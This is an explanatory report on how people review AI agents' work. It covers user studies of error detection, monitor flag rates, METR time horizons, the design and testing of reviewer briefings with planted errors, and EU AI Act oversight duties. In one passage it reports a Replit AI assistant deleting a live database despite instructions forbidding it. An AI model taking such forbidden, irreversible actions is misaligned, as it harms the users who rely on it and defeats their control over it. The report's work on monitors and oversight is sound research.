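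The study had only twelve participants, too few to settle much of this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. Telling 73% from 77% reliably would take roughly 1,700 judgments with each interface, and the study had 48. The interval for the effect on misplaced confidence runs from about zero to 1.88, so misplaced confidence probably did rise, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. Many participants also used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not take that much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

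### Errors that show in a diagram

Wu and colleagues tested software that turns the trace of a finished run into a workflow, a diagram whose boxes are the agent's operations and whose lines show how data passed between them. The reviewer can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some runs in an ordinary chat window, which showed a list of completed steps and the final output, and other runs with the workflow added.

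Participants read a description of a task and the prompt someone had written for it, watched a recorded run, and said whether the agent had completed the task. Two runs failed because the prompt misstated the task, and two because the agent did not follow the prompt.

| Job | What went wrong | Recognised with chat only | Recognised with workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
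| Sort news articles between a messaging channel and a spreadsheet | The prompt swapped the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Save lists of books on three sheets | The prompt left out the third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent added the old reviews too | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

Overall, participants judged 15 of 23 runs correctly with the workflow and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference. The workflow helped most when the error changed the shape of the diagram, as when the missing third sheet appeared as a missing branch. The fictional town did not change the diagram, because the agent had performed the right operation on a CV but drawn the wrong conclusion. With the customer reviews, the diagram showed that the agent had never used the list of old reviews to filter the new ones, but most participants overlooked this.

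People were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the prompt against the output, and in 5 of the 23 in which they didn't. One participant had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed that the agent had done the job. The difference doesn't prove that comparing sources caused the better judgments, since people who already suspected something had more reason to compare them.

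Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who called everything a failure would have had a perfect score. The workflow may have made some people better at finding errors and others just more critical, and the study design can't distinguish the two effects. Wu and colleagues also refined their software on the same tasks they used in the study. In ordinary use, the AI model that draws the diagram could misrepresent the run, and the reviewer would then check one AI's work against another's inaccurate account of it.

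### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming jobs each to do with a coding agent. In two jobs the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code.

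Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 jobs, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 jobs where they left it in, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high for the defects they missed as for the ones they fixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 3.49 for the misses and 4.14 for the fixes.

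Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on the jobs where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for only a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in jobs that came straight after one that failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a job with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Across the whole study, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

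### Has anyone told reviewers how reliable an agent is?

A limited search found no experiment that told reviewers an agent's measured success rate or its known types of failure. Such an experiment may exist, but Rabanser and colleagues still include human–agent interaction in their agenda for future research. In a 2025 experiment cited by Grunde-McLaughlin's group, He, Demartini and Gadiraju involved users in an agent's planning, but this did not lead to appropriate trust. Because the experiment tested a form of participation, it provides little evidence about disclosure.

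The programming study comes closest. Dissanayake and colleagues told everyone at the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code, but people still left most silent defects in. Like the warning about rotated photographs of moles, this one applied equally to every job. The study can't show whether the warning helped because every participant received it. After three jobs, participants also saw how their own solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, while their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have taught them what kind of defect to look for, or they may have improved with practice.

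Anything more specific about disclosure has to be inferred from experiments on single answers. In Yin's speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy figure lost most of its influence once people saw the model's record. Reviewers of agents see a distorted record because they miss many of the failures. Suppose an agent leaves a silent defect in 20 jobs out of 100 and its reviewer finds 39% of them. The reviewer has seen about 8 failures and will think the agent is right 92% of the time. If experience displaces a stated figure for agents as it did in Yin's experiments, the reviewer would believe the 92% even if told the correct figure of 80%.

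Reviewers can't judge from a success rate alone, even an accurate one, how much of a system's work they need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same target of 76% reliability.

Confidence scores could in principle show which runs to check, as they sometimes do for single answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their success rates better than older models' ratings did. The ratings also generally became better at separating successes from failures on a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, they did not become noticeably better at this,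 and in some of the newest models they were worse. None of this work showed the ratings to reviewers.

The case for describing known failures to reviewers is a little stronger, though it is also an inference. Descriptions helped people in Cabrera's woodpecker task, where they could see the condition described and had the skill to judge for themselves. Wu's participants likewise did best on errors that were visible in the diagram. Telling reviewers that an agent tends to drop one of several requested outputs might therefore help, because they can count the outputs. Telling them that it invents missing prices might help less, because in the aquarium task the people who noticed the invented price still didn't find the real one.

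The opposite risk is that an explanation raises trust without improving judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin's last study offers a partial parallel, since people became more confident but did not reject more wrong results. However, the interface in that study explained what the agent had done, while the soldier studies explained why an aid errs. No experiment on agents has tested explanations of why they err.

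All of these studies also asked people to judge work in which errors were common. At least half the results were wrong in Grunde-McLaughlin's last two studies, two-thirds of the code was faulty in the programming study, and every run was faulty in Wu's. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) object in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial verification tasks. A reviewer at work whose agent has succeeded thirty times in a row may not open the trace. A success rate or a list of known failures might matter most when the reviewer is deciding whether to look.

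## What should a briefing for reviewers of AI agents say?

Anyone who writes a briefing for reviewers of agents has to borrow from experiments on single answers. Suppose a company has software, called a monitor, that watches what an agent does and flags actions that look harmful. The company could hand its reviewers something like this:

> The agent's monitor is 95% accurate. AI can make mistakes, so please review its actions carefully.

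Both sentences may be true, but a reviewer who has read them still doesn't know which actions to inspect, how many flags will be false alarms, or whether the 95% figure applies to the work they are reviewing.

### Why one success rate misleads

An agent's success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. The earlier agent that got 99% of its steps right finished about 60% of its 50-step jobs. By the same calculation, 0.99ⁿ for a job of n steps, it would finish about 90% of 10-step jobs and 13% of 200-step jobs. To finish 95% of 50-step jobs, it would need to get 99.9% of its steps right.

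This formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the agent makes no mistakes in nine jobs out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets one step in ten wrong. It gets 99% of its steps right on average and finishes about 90% of its 50-step jobs. The success rate for steps therefore doesn't determine the rate for jobs, so the briefing should give a rate measured on whole jobs.

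The rate for whole jobs also depends on their length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

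The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, which makes k about 0.86. It succeeds on 93% of half-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks. If nine in ten of its jobs take half an hour and the rest take 40 hours, its overall success rate is 86%. A reviewer who handles only the long jobs and has read "86%" will expect nearly four times as many successes as there are.

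Time horizons make poor briefing material because people easily misread them. A 10-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR also measures task length by timing people who, like new hires, have little background on the task. A job that takes an experienced employee two hours may take a newcomer much longer, so the agent is less likely to succeed at it than a two-hour figure suggests. Many reviewers would most like to know the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

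The figures are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 literally, because the test contains few very long tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the AIs had almost as much difficulty with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A smooth curve can therefore misstate how an agent does on short jobs. Counts of successes in each band of task length, from the organisation's own records, would avoid both problems.

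An agent's reliability can differ greatly between tasks that take people the same amount of time. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR published the newest edition of its time horizon work in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this edition adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

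OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work show a similar spread. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software for serving models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Although the companies produced the data themselves, this is another reason to brief reviewers from records of the work they will review.

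Those records go out of date quickly. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. A reviewer still using the March figure in October would expect 77 failures in 100 tasks instead of 54.

An agent's published performance figure can change even if the agent doesn't. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which changed its published horizons. In τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents scored much better on the other 26. They also found that many agents do worse when someone rewords an instruction, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". An agent that passed its tests on neatly written requests may therefore do worse on requests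 from real customers.

### What a flag means

The 95% in the weak briefing could accurately describe a monitor with the same record as the earlier aid. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 941 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

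The monitor classifies 950 of 1,000 actions correctly (95%), but only 9 of its 58 flags are correct (about 16%). Someone who takes 95% as the chance that a flag is right will be surprised by the first few false alarms and may start to dismiss flags.

The briefing should say that about 9 of every 58 flagged actions are harmful, compared with about 1 of every 942 unflagged actions. If a check takes 5 minutes and always detects a harmful action, checking 58 flagged actions takes 290 minutes and finds about 9 harmful ones, or about 32 minutes for each. Checking 942 unflagged actions takes about 79 hours and finds about one.

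Spending 79 hours on one error is too much for many jobs, but it may be justified if the action cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A company can list irreversible actions in advance and have someone approve each one, whether or not the monitor flags it. The list should be short because every item adds checks.

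The briefing should also give the base rate, which here is 10 harmful actions in 1,000. If a new version of the agent caused only 1 in 1,000, the same monitor would still raise about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be for a harmful action. Reviewers might mistake the agent's improvement for a decline in the monitor's accuracy.

Finding the base rate takes many random audits of unflagged actions. Under Lijo's audit formula, it takes 299 audits in a row without a harmful action to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged actions are harmful.

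### A stronger briefing

Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common rule violation among the customer-service agents that Rabanser's group tested. The next briefing is for reviewers of an imaginary agent with that weakness. The briefing's figures come from an invented test with the same rates as before but ten times as many actions, because 10 harmful actions are too few to show a pattern.

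> This agent handles refund requests, and a monitor flags actions that may be harmful. The figures below come from 10,000 actions by version 4.2 in September 2026. Stop using them when the version number on your screen changes. The monitor flagged 585 actions, and 90 of them were harmful. Check every flagged action, but expect most of them to be fine. Of the 9,415 unflagged actions, 10 were harmful. Six of these were refunds on partial returns, where the customer sent back only part of an order and the agent refunded all of it. Check every partial return, flagged or not. To check a refund, open the warehouse receipt, count the items and add up their prices. Do not rely on the agent's summary, which may repeat its mistake. If there is no receipt, send the case to the returns desk.

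Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions were partial returns and the monitor flagged 76 of them. The instruction about partial returns then adds 424 checks. The table shows what those checks achieve, assuming a check always finds the problem.

| What the reviewer checks | Number of checks | Harmful actions found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions | 585 | 90 |
| Flagged actions and 424 others at random | 1,009 | about 90.5 |
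| Flagged actions and all partial returns | 1,009 | 96 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 |

A warning about partial returns suits a briefing because reviewers can see when a return is partial and have a receipt to check against. A warning that the agent tends to misread angry customers would be much harder for reviewers to use.

Researchers have tested some of these ingredients on single answers or alerts. For agents, all of them are inferences.

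| Part of the briefing | Tested or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How often flags and silences are right | Tested on alerts, with mixed results | Du's students spent checks better with these figures than with hit rates, but Schuler found no gain over giving no figure |
| A failure condition that reviewers can see | Tested on single answers, with mixed results | Cabrera's descriptions helped with woodpeckers but not clearly with hotel reviews or satellite images |
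| Separate figures for different kinds of work | Tested with a simulated robot | Talone's participants relied on the robot more where it was reliable, though they also learned the causes of its errors |
| The exact check to make | Inferred | Gegoff's participants decided better when they could compare the aid's details with a map, but nobody tested written instructions |
| The date and version of the figures | Inferred | Trust did not always follow changes in reliability in Rittenberg's experiments |
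| A general reminder that AI makes mistakes | Tested on single predictions, no clear benefit | Ventura's warning about mole photographs made little difference beyond the examples shown with it |

The stronger briefing could also do harm. A reviewer who knows about partial returns may check everything else less carefully, as Cabrera's group suspected some participants did. The briefing leaves 8,991 actions unchecked, 4 of them harmful, and telling reviewers so would be more honest than letting them assume those actions are safe.

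### Telling people once or at the moment of decision

A company can brief reviewers when they start the job, or show the information next to each decision so they don't have to remember it.

Warning reviewers at the right moment doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with an aid's advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. The feedback did not make them any better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

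The experiment also varied how much the display showed about how the aid worked. With the more transparent display, people decided more accurately and faster, and reported a lower workload. The feedback did not add to this benefit.

Perhaps people already knew they should be careful but didn't know what to check. The feedback resembles the second sentence of the weak briefing, except that it came when someone needed it. A prompt such as "compare the refund with the receipt" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one. The benefit of the transparent display may not carry over to agents either, since Grunde-McLaughlin's improved interface made people more confident without helping them reject more wrong results.

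Such feedback is also hard to give at work. To tell a reviewer that their trust is misplaced, the system has to know something about whether the advice is right, and a company that knew this for every case wouldn't need a reviewer. The company could give the feedback only on cases that somebody has audited or on errors that it planted itself.

Experiments point to different times for giving reviewers specific information about an aid. Cabrera's descriptions appeared next to the risky cases and sometimes helped, while Mozannar's participants did best with training beforehand.

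A sensible compromise is to explain the figures once, with practice cases, and then show a warning only where a known failure condition applies. Nobody has tested this on agents. In the refund example, a warning on all 10,000 actions would be relevant to only 1 in 100, and reviewers would soon learn to click past it. A warning only on flagged actions and partial returns would appear 1,009 times, and 96 of those actions, nearly 1 in 10, would be harmful.

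### Testing a briefing with planted errors

A company can test whether its briefing works by randomly assigning reviewers to different briefings, or to none, and mixing outputs with known errors into their usual queue. If a reviewer approves a planted harmful action, the system should record the approval without carrying out the action. The company then compares the groups on the share of planted errors they catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject.

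Suppose a company tests the weak briefing against two alternatives. The last two columns apply the same rates to 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

| Briefing | Planted errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Real errors caught | Correct outputs sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 5% | 50 | 495 |
| Alarming | 70% | 25% | 70 | 2,475 |
| Specific | 70% | 5% | 70 | 495 |

The alarming briefing catches as many errors as the specific one, but at the cost of 1,980 more wrong rejections. Signal detection theory offers a single measure of discrimination,

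d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. The weak briefing scores 1.64, the alarming one 1.20 and the specific one 2.17. On these figures, the alarming briefing made people more suspicious and also worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The planted errors should include kinds that the briefing doesn't mention. Suppose 60 of every 100 real errors are the kind the briefing describes, and reviewers used to catch half of each kind. With the new briefing, they catch 80% of the described errors but only 30% of the others, because they have become less watchful for those. They now catch 60 errors instead of 50. If an update to the agent then changes the mix so that only 30 of every 100 errors are the described kind, they catch 45, fewer than the 50 they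 would have caught without the briefing.

A company needs about 90 planted errors per briefing to reliably tell a 50% catch rate from a 70% one, and more if a few people judge all of them, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. At a realistic rate of 1 error in 100 outputs, that means 9,000 outputs per briefing. Planting errors more often is quicker, but reviewers who keep meeting errors will probably look harder than usual. The company should also log whether reviewers opened the receipt, and repeat the test some weeks later, because the effects of a briefing can fade.

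The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse the cases in which reviewers override a system, and use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. This is worth doing, but an override log contains only the errors that reviewers thought they saw. Planting errors for reviewers to find also shows which kinds they miss.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these include systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The duties would not normally apply to an agent that books travel or writes ordinary software.

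The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to state in their instructions the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. Article 15, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

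The weak briefing would probably fall short of this if the provider knew about the partial returns. But the Article 13 duty doesn't specify a metric, so a provider might be able to declare 95% overall accuracy and leave out the chance that a flag is right. The instructions go to the deployer, where someone still has to combine the provider's figures with the local base rate and turn them into something a reviewer can use.

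*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

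None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An agent could lose the exemption when its provider replaces the underlying model, if that counts as a significant change.

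The same regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

### Is disclosure enough to show reasonable care?

Reasonable care is the usual negligence standard in countries such as England and the United States, but Articles 13 to 15 of the Act don't use the phrase. The Act still raises a similar question, because a provider could think that sending a notice fulfills its duty to keep people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this and argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely.

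The wording partly supports both sides. "Remain aware" describes a state of mind, which a notice might be enough to produce. But the article begins by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a notice that changes nobody's behaviour does little for effective oversight. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

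Article 9, on risk management, gives a stronger reason not to rely on disclosure alone. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could make its refund agent check each refund against the receipt, but only warned deployers about partial returns, would have done only part of what the article requires.

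Pushing reviewers towards more caution isn't automatically safer in law or in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may have an incentive to encourage people to reject too many outputs, because automation bias is the only bias Article 14 names. Those wrong rejections would harm the deployer and the people whose applications were turned down.

The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls their workload and working conditions, which also contribute to it. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. If it then gives each of them 600 actions to review in a day, they won't have time to open the receipts, however the provider's instructions are worded.

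Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove, since for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Planted errors avoid this problem because the company knows the right answer in advance. A company that tested its briefing, found that reviewers still missed half the errors, and then changed the reviewers' work would have much better evidence of care than a company with only the notice it sent. Testing carries a legal risk, because a company that finds the same result and changes nothing has documented its own failure. Some companies may avoid testing for that reason, and a regulator or court that treated a signed notice as sufficient would reward them for that.
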